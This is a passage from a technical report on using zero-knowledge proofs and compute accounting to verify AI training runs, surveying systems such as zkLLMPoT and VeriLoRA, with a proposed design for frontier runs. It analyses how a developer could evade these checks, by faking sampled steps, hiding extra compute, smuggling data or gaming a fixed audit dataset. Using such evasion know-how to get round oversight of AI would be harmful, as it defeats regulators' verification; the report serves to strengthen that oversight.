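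On a 7-billion-weight model, VeriLoRA's prover spent 47% of its time opening commitments when the input was 64 tokens long and 26% when it was 2,048 tokens long. Openings for the frozen weights took about 11.5 seconds regardless of input length, while openings for intermediate values rose from 6 to 55 seconds. The share of time spent calculating the witness rose from 4% to 16%.

ZKTorch, another of the six, spent 56% of its time making commitments, while Expander spent at least 80% on sumchecks. A chip designed to speed up one of these operations would therefore help some systems a lot and others very little.

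Running out of memory can make a proof impossible. The 13-billion-weight fine-tuning step used 56 gigabytes of chip memory at 2,048 tokens, too much for the 40-gigabyte version of the A100. A system called DeepProve could not prove anything about a 7-billion-weight model in any configuration the team tried.

Software changes don't always make proving faster. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM, a system that proves that a finished model produced a given output, but the time to prove one layer only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because some changes slowed it down about as much as the others sped it up.

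While testing zkLLM's code, they also found that it did not tie the values of the weights to the claim, so the proof still passed when they changed the weights. This was a flaw in that version of the code, and fixing it might not add much time. But research code may leave out checks that a real overseer would need, so its timings may be too optimistic.

### Proving a test score without proving the training

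Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of the training steps by proving something about the finished model. Their system, zkLLMPoT, works in this order:

1. The auditor fixes a scoring rule and a range of acceptable scores. The simplest rule is the model's loss on a text. The developer turns the rule and the model's architecture, both of which are public, into equations.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
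3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the texts, then commits to the score and to the output of every layer.
5. The developer proves the calculation backwards from the score. For each layer, a sumcheck turns a claim about the layer's output into one claim about its weights and another about its input, which is the previous layer's output.
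6. The auditor checks that the claims link up and match the commitments, and that the score is in the agreed range.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the test with published results for a model that had extra training on biomedical text. The extra training lowered its loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99 and raised its loss on its original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor checking that a developer had done such training could set the limit at, say, 1.1. For a new task, the auditor would first have to test some models to find a sensible limit.

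The headline proving times are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. These are for a test of 512 tokens, about a page of text, on one A100 chip with 40 gigabytes of memory. The proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 mebibytes, and checking takes less than half a second.

Liang and colleagues calculated these times by timing the main types of operation separately, using made-up numbers in tables of the right size, and adding the results according to how often each model uses each operation. For some operations, they estimated the time from measurements at other sizes. They explain how to join the pieces into one proof and how to mask the secret values, but they do not report the time for a complete proof that does both.

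The times also exclude the commitment to the weights, which took 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. At the measured rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, it would take about half an hour for the 13-billion-weight model. The developer has to make this commitment only once for each finished model.

Results from other systems suggest that the estimates are roughly right. In Xia and colleagues' survey, zkLLM takes 803 seconds on the same type of chip to prove a calculation on 2,048 tokens for a 13-billion-weight model, or about 0.39 seconds per token, compared with 0.26 for zkLLMPoT. The survey also lists a much faster system from the company Attestable, which proved the output of a 31-billion-weight model at 53 tokens per second on an H100.

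A realistic safety test would be much longer than one page. For the 13-billion-weight model, a test with 1,000 questions of 512 tokens each would take about 36 hours to prove, at 131 seconds per question. That is practical for a test that an overseer requires once before release.

A developer that used ten times the compute it declared, trained on forbidden data or copied a competitor's weights could produce the same zkLLMPoT proof as an honest developer, although Liang and colleagues call the method a proof of training.

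The system's secrecy depends on the auditor following the procedure correctly, which Liang and colleagues assume it will do even if it then tries to learn the weights from the messages. That assumption is reasonable for a regulator, but a rival state might break the rules to see what it could learn.

### Proofs about people's records

Proofs could help protect personal data in training sets by showing that the developer limited what the model could learn from any one person. The usual way to set this limit is to build a form of differential privacy into the gradient steps. At each step, the software calculates a separate gradient for each example and shortens any that exceed a fixed length. If the maximum length is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The software then sums the gradients and adds random noise. The cap on length keeps any single record from changing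 the weights by much, and the noise hides the small change it does make.

Without a proof, outsiders have to trust that the developer shortened every gradient properly and added the declared noise. A proof has to show both. The developer must not be able to choose the noise, because it could choose values close to zero.

An early system, Confidential-DPproof, took about 100 hours to prove private training of a logistic regression model with 41,000 weights. The model learned from features of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The proof was interactive, so the auditor had to stay online throughout and had no file to pass on to anyone else.

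Another system, VeriDP, is much faster. Xia and colleagues measured 10.6 seconds for one private training step of a network with about 102,000 weights, using only an ordinary processor. The proof was about 4 kilobytes. VeriDP's creators report 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example for networks with up to 11.2 million weights, with memory as the main limit.

Such a proof shows that the model can reveal only a limited amount about a person, but not that the developer had the right to use that person's data.

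Developers can also prove limits on the kind of data they use. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the researchers capped medical examples at 600 in each pass through the data, and the developer proved it had stayed within the cap. However, the count depends on the labels the developer gave the examples before committing to them. If the developer labelled a patient's letter as general text, the proof would still pass.

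Finding out whether a model learned from particular people's records is harder. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives the example of a bank that suspects, after a data breach, that another company has trained a credit-scoring model on the bank's customer records. To prove this in the usual way, the bank would have to show the records to a court or an auditor. That could itself break the EU's data protection law, which restricts the use of personal data to the purposes for which it was collected.

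The bank could test the model for signs that it had memorised the records. With zkLLMPoT, for example, an auditor could ask the developer to prove the model's loss on one record, since an unusually low loss is a common sign of memorisation. But the auditor would have to send the record to the developer. Sharma adds that such tests give only probabilities. To know how often they give false positives, an auditor would need a comparison model trained without the record, and an outsider can't produce one. The bank could also plant hidden marks in its data, but it would have to plant them before the theft, and the thief might remove them.

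Sharma's protocol has three parties:

1. Before the training, the bank publishes a commitment to its records on a public ledger, which also records the date.
2. The company that trains the model publishes a commitment to its training data.
3. After the training, the company publishes a proof that each gradient step used the committed data correctly. The proof also shows, for each training record, whether it belongs to the bank's set.
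4. The auditor checks the proof against the two commitments without seeing any of the records.

Sharma tested the protocol on a public dataset of credit card customers with up to 23 facts about each person, using linear and logistic regression. Each step took about 3 seconds to prove and produced a proof of about 80 kilobytes, which the auditor checked in about half a second. The protocol identified every record from the bank's set and no others.

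Checking whether a record belongs to the bank's set adds about 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds per record. For a million records, that would be about 20 gigabytes and 75 minutes of computing.

The protocol still has a serious gap. The company commits to its data twice, by column for the training proof and by record for the comparison with the bank's data, but the protocol does not prove that both commitments contain the same data. A dishonest company could train on the stolen records and supply harmless ones for the comparison. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work. During the project, Sharma also found and fixed a flaw in the linear regression part, where the verifier did not check that the model's errors matched the true labels.

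Even without the gap, the company would have to cooperate, so a court or regulator might have to order it to produce the proof. The protocol looks up each record by a value calculated from its exact contents, so a thief who altered one digit in each record would probably escape detection. The protocol also makes the final weights public, which a credit-scoring company might accept but a frontier developer would not.

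### The measurements compared

Liang's and Waiwitlikhit's systems make the model's architecture public, and the scheme in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reveals most of the training settings. None of the other researchers claims to hide the architecture.

The times in the table come from different chips and different levels of precision, so small differences between them mean little.

| System | What it proves | Model and hardware | Proving time | Proof size | What stays secret |
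|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and Policharla's system | Training on committed data | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights; one server | 1 hour for commitments, then 10 minutes | 350 MB | Data and weights |
| zkDL | One training step | 16-layer network | Under 1 minute per step | Under 20 KB per step | Data and weights |
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | All training steps so far | VGG-11, 10 million weights | About 15 minutes per step | 1.6 MB in total | Data and weights |
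| ZkAudit | Training steps, then answers to an auditor's questions | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million weights | 328 seconds per step | 9 KB per step | Data and weights |
| VeriLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | One fine-tuning step on one example | OPT-13B, 13 billion weights; one 80 GB A100 | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments | 233 MB of commitments | Data, frozen weights and small matrices |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | A whole fine-tuning run on committed data, within set limits | Unnamed model; 2–4 chips with 80 GB each | 17–31 seconds per step | 4–6 MB in total | Data and, if the developer wishes, the choice of batches |
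| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | The finished model's score on the auditor's texts | 1.1–1.5 billion and 13 billion weights; one 40 GB A100 | 41–59 and 131 seconds, adding up separate operations; commitments extra | 17–20 MiB for the smaller models | Weights and training data |
| Confidential-DPproof | Private training | Logistic regression, 41,000 weights | About 100 hours | No file, because the proof is interactive | Data and weights |
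| VeriDP | One private training step | 102,000 weights; ordinary processor | 10.6 seconds | 4 KB | Training data |
| Sharma's protocol | Training steps, and overlap with someone else's records | Linear and logistic regression, up to 23 inputs | About 3 seconds per step | 80 KB per step, plus 20 KB per record | Both sides' records; the final weights are public |

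## Could zero-knowledge proofs cover a frontier training run?

Researchers have produced zero-knowledge proofs of single fine-tuning steps for models with up to 13 billion weights. A frontier run updates hundreds of billions of weights hundreds of thousands of times. In 2025 Baker and colleagues estimated that producing a proof takes about 500,000 times as much computing as the work it covers. At that rate, proving all of a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion, more than the annual GDP of the United States.

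### Where the 500,000-fold estimate comes from

The estimate is rough and covers a finished model answering prompts, not training. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one calculation by a model with 13 billion weights. Without a proof, the same model on the same type of chip can produce 668 tokens per second. Baker and colleagues treated the 803 seconds as the time needed to prove one token, which makes proving a token about 536,000 times slower than producing it (803 × 668).

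However, the calculation covered 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues spread the 803 seconds over all of them, which gives an overhead of only about 260 times. They also timed zkLLM on one layer of a model with 7 billion weights, and the proof took 249 to 341 times as long as running the layer.

Either count can be right, depending on the task. When a model answers a prompt, it writes one token at a time, and a prover that started afresh for each token would spend 803 seconds on every one. In training, the text already exists and the model predicts all the tokens of a passage in one pass, so the lower figure is a better guide to that part of training.

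Training also involves gradients and updates, which are harder to prove. Xia and colleagues found that proving a light fine-tuning step took between 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as running it. Nobody has measured the overhead for a full pre-training step, in which every weight changes. Even at 11,100 times, proving all of a $100 million run would cost about $1.1 trillion.

### Why sampling has to reach inside a step

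Suppose an overseer spends $1 million on proofs, or 1% of the cost of the run. At an overhead of 500,000 times, this pays to prove 2 parts in 100 million of the run, which is 0.02 of a step if the run has a million steps. At an overhead of 11,100 times, it pays to prove about 0.9 of a step.

If 1% of the steps in a training record are false, a replay needs to check about 300 random steps to have a 95% chance of finding one of them. Proving 300 whole steps would cost about $330 million at the lower overhead and $15 billion at the higher one, so an affordable proof can cover only a small part of each step it examines.

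Matrix multiplication makes this possible because each number in the result depends on only one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. In the small example used for Freivalds' test, the bottom-right number was 3×6 + 4×8 = 50, which a verifier can check without looking at the other three results. If the developer has already committed to all the matrices with Merkle trees, it can open one row, one column and one result inside a zero-knowledge proof. The verifier chooses which result to check and learns only that it was correct.

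### A design for a whole run

In June 2026, Peigné and colleagues, who work at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in Paris and at Sorbonne University, published a design based on this kind of sampling. It covers dense pre-training, in which every weight works on every token. Their worked example is Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights, and they assume a training budget of $100 million. The design works as follows:

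1. **Specification.** The developer writes a machine-readable description of one complete training step, including the layers and their sizes, the number format, the rule for updating weights, the order of the data and the way the chips exchange results. This document stays private.
2. **Commitment.** Before the run, the developer publishes a single hash that fixes the specification, the dataset, the starting weights and any limits it promises to respect.
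3. **Genesis proof.** The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step from the committed starting weights, then proves that it followed the specification.
4. **Hashes during the run.** At every step, the chips compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in each layer. The developer publishes these in a chain, so that it cannot later replace one.
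5. **Network taps.** A device that the auditor controls hashes the traffic between servers.
6. **Challenge.** The auditor signs the end of the chain and then reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed decides which steps, layers and numbers the developer must prove.
7. **Step proofs.** The developer reloads the weights for a chosen step and repeats the calculation on its own chips. It feeds the chosen numbers into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a public checking program.

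The virtual machine's program checks only that each number matches a hash from the run and that the arithmetic connecting the numbers is correct, without repeating the training. Recursion then combines the proofs into one file of about 200 kilobytes.

Without the genesis proof, the commitment would be only a signed statement of intent. The developer cannot prepare the first step in advance because it does not know which examples the auditor will pick. But the genesis proof shows only that the developer can carry out the procedure it described. The developer could still switch to another procedure at the second step, which the later proofs are meant to detect.

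The taps guard against a different kind of fraud, in which a developer invents hashes for a run that never took place and makes them agree with each other. The proof shows that a number sent between servers appears both in the developer's hashes and in the message the tap recorded. The taps resemble those in Cankaya's design. Peigné and colleagues also describe a weaker version that uses network cards with signed software. Developers could adopt it sooner, but the auditor would have to trust the card's manufacturer.

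One copy of the example model's weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so keeping the weights for the latest 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. If the auditor wants to challenge any step after the run ends, the developer must either keep every copy or be able to recreate it exactly from older checkpoints. Otherwise, the auditor has to finish checking each group of steps before the developer deletes the weights. If the developer cannot produce a number the auditor chose, the audit fails. Letting the auditor pick another number would allow a dishonest developer to delete files that would expose the cheating.

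### How the architecture stays hidden

Baker and colleagues also objected that existing proofs do not hide the model's architecture. Most systems turn a particular model into equations, and the verifier needs those equations to check the proof.

Peigné and colleagues use the same checking program for every model, from a small prototype to a frontier system. The program reads the specification as a secret input and confirms that its hash matches the one published before the run. The auditor can still work out the number of layers from the published hashes, and could estimate the model's size from the amount of storage it needs.

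### Checking the arithmetic that the chips really did

Existing provers work in fixed point, whereas the new design checks the chips' own floating-point results. It splits each number into its sign, digits and exponent, which are whole numbers that a proof can handle. The equations show that the chip combined and rounded these parts correctly.

A chip that keeps three significant figures, for example, adds 4 to 1,000 and gets 1,000. To prove that this rounding is correct, the prover writes the exact answer as 100 × 10 + 4 and shows that the remainder, 4, is less than half of 10. For real chips, Peigné and colleagues estimate that each multiplication and addition needs about 90 equations. Activation functions are easier to prove because their inputs are 16-bit numbers, which have only 65,536 possible values, so a lookup table can list every one.

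Freivalds' test would check a whole matrix much faster, but it rejects honest results when the chips round. Suppose the same chip multiplies the row (1,000, 4) by the column (1, 1). The exact answer is 1,004, which the chip rounds to 1,000. If the verifier picks r = 2, multiplying the chip's answer by r gives 2,000. Multiplying the column by r first gives (2, 2), and then 1,000×2 + 4×2 = 2,008, which the chip rounds to 2,010. Because 2,000 and 2,010 differ, the test rejects the chip's honest answer.

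The design therefore recomputes sampled numbers one at a time. In the example model, checking every number in one of the smaller matrix products would take about 50 trillion equations, or 14 hours on 1,024 chips at the speed Peigné and colleagues assume. Checking 4,605 of the product's 33.5 million numbers would take about seven seconds.

The figure of 4,605 comes from the same formula as replay sampling. If 1% of the numbers in a matrix are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random picks miss all of them is:

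(1 − 0.01)^4,605 ≈ 10^−20

This sampling is very likely to catch widespread errors, but it quickly becomes less effective as errors become rarer. If 0.1% of the numbers are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 1%. If only one of 33.5 million numbers is wrong, the chance of sampling it is about 0.014%. Peigné and colleagues list as an open problem how small a change could still help someone cheat.

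The 10^−20 figure also applies to a single matrix, not the whole run. If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor examines 1,000 steps, the chance of missing every false one is about 4 in 100,000. If only one step in 100,000 is false, the same audit would miss it 99% of the time. Peigné and colleagues describe the protection as "detection-grade".

Proving 1,000 complete steps would also cost about $14 million, or 14% of the assumed budget. A cheaper proposed mix, at about $326,000, combines 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or more layers, and only 10 complete steps. This would almost certainly catch a developer that faked everything in 1% of the steps. But each step contains about 2,600 matrix multiplications, and if the developer faked only one of them in each of the same 1% of steps, the mix would have less than a one-in-five chance of finding it.

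### Ex-ante attestation: promising a limit and proving it

In an ex-ante attestation, the developer commits to a limit before the run and proves at each checked step that it has kept to it. For a compute limit, the checking program calculates the step's FLOP from the private specification, adds it to the running total and compares that total with the limit. Each step proof therefore needs only one more addition and one more comparison, which take almost no extra computation.

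If the imagined run from earlier, with 600 billion active weights and 80 trillion tokens, uses 100 million tokens per step, then by the rule of thumb each step takes 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The whole run needs 800,000 steps. If the developer has promised to stay below 3 × 10^26 FLOP, it can produce valid proofs only up to step 833,333.

A zero-knowledge proof covering 833,333 training steps does not prevent the developer from running more, so an agreement would have to require proofs at regular intervals and treat a missing proof as a violation.

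A developer could also try to keep the count low by lying about the model or the data. Peigné and colleagues consider several ways to do this:

- **A bigger model.** The committed starting weights would have the wrong shape for the specification. Opening a single weight during the genesis proof would reveal a model that is wider than declared. Extra layers would break the chain of hashes between layers and add traffic that the taps could see.
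- **More data.** If the developer secretly trained on ten times as much data as it committed to, nine out of ten examples would be missing from the committed dataset, and two random checks would have a 99% chance of finding one. For 10% extra data, the auditor would need 49 checks.
- **More steps.** The taps would count more exchanges between servers than the developer had declared.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000. That is far less than it would cost to check every detail of the procedure, because a developer has to falsify a lot to hide a large amount of compute.

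The design would leak a secret by making the running total public, because anyone could subtract one total from the next to find the FLOP per step. In the imagined run, someone who also knew that a step used 100 million tokens could divide 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP by 6 × 100 million to get 600 billion, the number of active weights. The developer could avoid this by keeping the total secret and proving only that it was below the limit.

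Attestations can cover other promises, such as that the run included no reinforcement learning, or that a public classifier flagged less than a certain share of the training data. For the second promise, the developer runs the classifier on random samples inside the proof. By the standard formula for such estimates, about 23,000 samples are enough to be 99% sure that the share flagged across all the data would be no more than one percentage point above the share flagged in the sample. The proof does not correct for the classifier's own errors.

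### Measured costs and estimated costs

Nobody has built the system. Peigné and colleagues estimate that it would slow training by 2% to 10%, but they have measured only part of that slowdown.

| Item | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable | Training 1.6% to 8.2% slower | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100 chips |
| Hashing values during training | 0.5% to 1.5% slower | Estimate for software that still needs optimising |
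| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% of the budget | Estimate |
| Equations per multiplication and addition | About 90 | Estimate; could be 50 to 150 |
| Proving speed | 1 million equations per second per chip | Assumption, possibly optimistic |
| Proof of one complete step | 7 hours on 1,024 chips, about $14,000 | Calculated from the two rows above |
| All step proofs during a run | About $326,000 | Calculated for the suggested mix |
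| Time to a working proof of concept | About 36 months | Forecast |

The measured slowdown was smallest for passages of 2,048 tokens and largest for passages of 8,192. Most of it came from calculating the gradients for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. This calculation alone became 23% to 82% slower, with larger slowdowns for longer passages. A training run that uses much longer passages could therefore slow down by more than 10%. Still, the AI company Thinking Machines reportedly accepts a slowdown of about 5% to make its own training repeatable.

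The tests also used only one way of dividing a model among chips. Frontier developers often also split each layer across the chips in a server, and the methods that made this repeatable cut the speed of the links between those chips by 64% to 89%. Peigné and colleagues think custom software could recover the loss, but they have not yet tested it in a full run.

The seven-hour figure needs even more caution because it assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek's largest batches had 94.4 million, about 46,000 times as many. Each gradient is a sum over every token in the batch, so checking one from a real training step would take much longer. The developer could reduce this work by hashing partial sums during training and letting the auditor check a sample of them, but that would require more hashing.

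Xia and colleagues cite a real system that takes a similar approach. It commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later repeats sampled pieces of the computation in trusted hardware, without zero-knowledge proofs. It slowed training by 11% to 36%, more than Peigné and colleagues expect for their own design. The two are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that recording a run could add more overhead than planned.

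### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

Backpropagation is the part of a training step that calculates the gradients by working backwards through the layers. Peigné and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of it for a model with a million weights or more. They call producing one the riskiest milestone in their plan, because a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

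Taken literally, the claim is wrong. Kaizen proved complete gradient steps for an image classifier with 10 million weights. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, zkDL did the same for a network of that size in less than a second per batch. Peigné and colleagues themselves mention zkDL's work on models with tens of millions of weights.

Their detailed description of the problem is narrower and better supported. The task is to prove backpropagation through a full language model in the chips' own floating-point arithmetic, with gradients that match the chips' results bit for bit. Kaizen and zkDL proved the training of image classifiers in whole-number arithmetic. VeriLoRA handled language models with up to 13 billion weights, but it also converted the numbers to whole numbers and updated only small matrices added to the model.

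Researchers already know how to prove backpropagation in zero knowledge, but it is unclear whether they can do it with floating-point arithmetic and at a practical speed. A transformer (the usual design for language models) with a million weights is tiny by current standards, so a research group could test this part of the design on one well before anyone builds taps for a large cluster.

### Progress since June 2026

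Peigné and colleagues predicted a working proof of concept within about 36 months, or by about the middle of 2029. They compared this with six to ten years for designing, making and installing special verification chips. Their forecast depends on several research groups solving different parts of the problem at the same time.

Proofs about finished models have become much faster. Attestable reports a speed of 53 tokens per second, about 20 times that of zkLLM, on a model more than twice as large, although the chips were different. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable described its benchmarks as alpha results. As of 12 August 2026, it had not released anything that would let outsiders repeat the test. It also had not said which proof system it used, so nobody else could judge the system's security.

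Attestable's prover works with 8-bit whole numbers, which suggests another way around the floating-point problem. If developers trained models in whole-number arithmetic, the order of additions would no longer affect the result, and Freivalds' test would work. No frontier developer is known to do all its pre-training this way, and models might not learn as well. A group including Goldwasser and Thaler has instead worked on a version of sumcheck that tolerates small rounding errors. Peigné and colleagues expect this version to cut the largest part of the computation needed for proving by a factor of 10 to 100, if it can be made secure for training.

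Work on the network side has moved more slowly. Xia and colleagues, writing after Peigné and colleagues published their design, knew of no published system that commits to a model's values as they pass through the network. The taps in Peigné and colleagues' design would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second and match the traffic to particular numbers in the model. The standard software for communication between Nvidia chips does not guarantee a fixed layout for that traffic, so someone would have to modify the software or persuade Nvidia to support a fixed format.

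### Is a million-fold overhead acceptable?

In August 2026, people who work on verifying AI computing debated whether the computational overhead of proofs still mattered if the verifier sampled rarely enough. They were discussing the slightly different task of showing that a data centre was only answering prompts and not secretly training a model.

One participant had found that proving a single output token took more than a million times as much computing as generating it. The measurement used very small models and the exact floating-point arithmetic of the chips. An operator that used 0.1% of its computing for proofs could still prove about one token in every billion, so a cheater could expect to produce about a billion false tokens before getting caught. If each token carried a few bytes of hidden data, the cheater could smuggle out a few gigabytes, too little to coordinate a large training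 run.

The reply was that the calculation ignored context. To prove one new token, the prover must account for all the text before it. With an average of 10,000 earlier tokens, the overhead rises by a factor of about 10,000, so the operator could prove only one token in 10 trillion.

The first participant answered that the operator could avoid most of this work. Models store intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. If the operator published hashes of these results, a proof could start from them and cover only the newest token. But the operator could then hide about 30 kilobytes in each false result, instead of a single token, and about 30 terabytes in a billion false results.

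The participant still considered this tolerable, which seems reasonable for stopping secret training. One full set of gradients for a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, so 30 terabytes would carry about 30 uncompressed updates. Compression could raise that to several thousand, but a large run needs hundreds of thousands. However, 30 terabytes is far too much if the goal is to protect secrets, since Kimi K3's weights would fit into it 19 times.

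The same reasoning applies only partly to checking a declared training run. The objection about context is weaker there, because the model processes a whole passage at once. Sampling one in a billion of DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would give 33,000 tokens. If the developer had falsified the predictions for one token in 10,000, that sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. But the prover must also show that each sampled token's gradients went into the update together with those of millions of other tokens, which takes a lot of computation when batches are large.

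### Runs the design doesn't cover yet

Peigné and colleagues list thirteen open problems, and several concern the kinds of training that leading developers now use.

**Mixture-of-experts models.** The current design would not cover DeepSeek's model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The specification describes a fixed series of calculations, but the calculations in a mixture-of-experts model depend on which experts it selects for each token as it runs. The developer would have to commit to each selection and prove that the model picked the experts with the highest scores, including how it settled ties. The layout of the network traffic would also change with each selection, making the traffic harder to tap. The proofs might not require much more computation, because the amount depends mainly on the active weights.

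In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so the developer cannot commit to the training data before the run. Instead, the developer would have to commit to the random numbers used to produce each answer, then prove that the model at that point in training produced that answer and that the reward was correct. Proving the reward is fairly simple when a fixed rule sets it, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. If another trained model gives the rewards, that model needs its own verified training record. For this reason, Peigné and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and coding problems.

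The taps capture only traffic between servers, not traffic between chips inside the same server. Chips could hash this internal traffic themselves in a protected mode, but Nvidia's current version of that mode does not offer the necessary functions or speed.

**Hardware faults.** At large scale, chips give a wrong answer without reporting an error roughly once every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. A run the size of the example model's uses about 10 million chip-hours, so it could contain 100 to 1,000 such faults. An honest developer could not prove a step that contained one, and nobody yet has a reliable test to tell these faults from cheating.

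Developers increasingly spread one training run over several data centres. The auditor would need taps on links controlled by different companies, or even different countries. It would then have to combine records from clocks that are slightly out of sync, and decide what to do if one site's records were missing or false.

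## What does a valid proof leave unanswered?

Even if researchers solve all thirteen of Peigné and colleagues' open problems, a proof that passes every check gives a regulator good evidence only that one exact statement about one run is true. That may not settle the decision at hand. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier might establish that a developer trained a model with fewer than X operations, or that the model scored below Y on a test, but someone still has to show that those limits address the danger. Where nobody can set a precise limit, they suggest a conservative one, reviewed regularly as understanding improves.

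### A run that has not started

Before a training run starts, a developer can commit to a plan and, with an ex-ante attestation, to a limit that later proofs enforce, but it cannot do the same for capability. Peigné and colleagues class benchmark results among the properties that nobody can know at the start, and leave them to a single proof about the final weights after the run. A regulator deciding whether to approve a run before it starts therefore has only a forecast of the model's capability.

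The best remedy is probably to approve the run in stages. In the imagined run of 800,000 steps, the regulator could approve the first 200,000, which would use about 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and require proved test results for that checkpoint before the developer continued. The developer would bear the cost of the delay. The regulator would still have to forecast what the finished model could do, because a model a quarter of the way through training is weaker, but it could base that forecast on real results.

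Proved test results can mislead too. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) attacked schemes that certify a model's accuracy in zero knowledge. By engineering the training data, they produced a model with a certified score of over 99% on the audit dataset that scored less than 30% on fresh samples of the same kind. The proof was valid, but it covered only the fixed audit dataset. Luck and colleagues propose stricter security definitions and a protocol template that meets them. Liang and colleagues' method already guards against part of the problem, because the auditor chooses the texts after the developer has committed to the weights.

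Fresh test questions still cover only the dangers the auditor thought of. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, because methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet good enough.

The regulator also needs to know that the model on sale is the one it tested. An inspector could query the public service and ask for proof that the tested weights produced the answers. The proofs would cover only the answers the inspector checked, but random checks would make it risky for the developer to serve most users a different model.

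### Runs that nobody declared

A valid proof about one training run does not show whether the developer carried out others. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking declared computing and checking for undeclared computing. They argue that a party planning a violation would exploit the weaker check, so the system is about as good as that check. If proofs exposed 99% of false declarations but inspectors found only 30% of undeclared runs, the chance of catching a determined violator would be close to 30%.

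For known data centres, the main remedy is compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes it as keeping a register of what the chips did, letting a verifier check the register, and then showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. In one version, the verifier works out how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

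Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Suppose a developer declares the imagined run of 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, over 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the run accounts for about 201 million of those chip-hours, or 93%. In the other 15 million, the chips could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold.

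The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At 50%, the same run accounts for only 161 million chip-hours, and a quarter of the cluster's time looks suspicious even if the developer was honest but inefficient. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. A verifier who assumes a high figure will seldom overlook an undeclared run but will often suspect honest developers. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed figure on what similar clusters have achieved, and giving developers technical help to reach it.

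Power meters could reduce the error, although power use is an imperfect measure of how much computing a chip does. Heat alone can affect a chip's speed, and Meta noticed that the throughput of its Llama 3 training varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

Tracking chips outside known data centres requires a register of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could count chips where they are installed and use cameras to confirm that they stay there. States could start this at once if they agreed to let inspectors in. Inspectors might also verify the location of future chips by how quickly they respond to servers in known places, as long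 as nobody could extract the chips' secret keys.

The UN board also describes a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and cloud companies would confirm the notice before supplying the computing. This would not cover developers that own their chips, or cloud companies in countries outside the agreement.

Employees can reveal what a register misses, and large AI projects have hundreds of them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to send staff regularly to an office that the verifier controls, so that a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower. They think such programmes would be fairly easy to set up but are unsure how well they would work, because a project might employ only people loyal to it.

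Accounting will also become harder, because training a model of any given capability takes fewer chips as chips and algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that states could prevent such training indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models long enough for governments to understand them and prepare defences.

### Data that do not match their label

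A commitment fixes a dataset's contents but does not show what they are. A developer can hash a collection of files labelled "licensed news articles, no personal data" even if the label is false. A proof of training then shows only that the model was trained on those files.

An auditor can rely less on labels by choosing its own tests for the committed data. Allen and colleagues note that ZkAudit accepts any function an auditor chooses. An auditor could supply a classifier that looks for medical records, and the developer would prove the classifier's result without showing the files.

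A valid proof that a dataset passes a classifier doesn't show that the classifier caught all the forbidden material. Suppose 80,000 of the 8 billion samples in a dataset like DeepSeek's contain forbidden material, and the classifier misses 5% of them. If the developer removes every sample the classifier flags and proves that the rest pass, the proof is valid even though 4,000 forbidden samples remain.

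Signatures help with data from identifiable suppliers. A hospital or publisher could sign each record it supplies, and the developer could prove that every record in the dataset has a valid signature. This shows who supplied each record, but not that the record is true or that the supplier had the right to share it. Baker and colleagues warn that suppliers could be compromised, and that someone could generate synthetic data for a harmful purpose. Signatures also help little with text collected from the open web, because most of it is unsigned.

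For those data, an inspector could read a small random sample on the developer's premises. If 1% of the data are mislabelled, 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled sample. The developer would give up a little secrecy, because the inspector would see those 300 samples. The check could catch widespread mislabelling, but it would almost certainly miss the 4,000 forbidden samples among 8 billion.

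### Mistakes in the checking program

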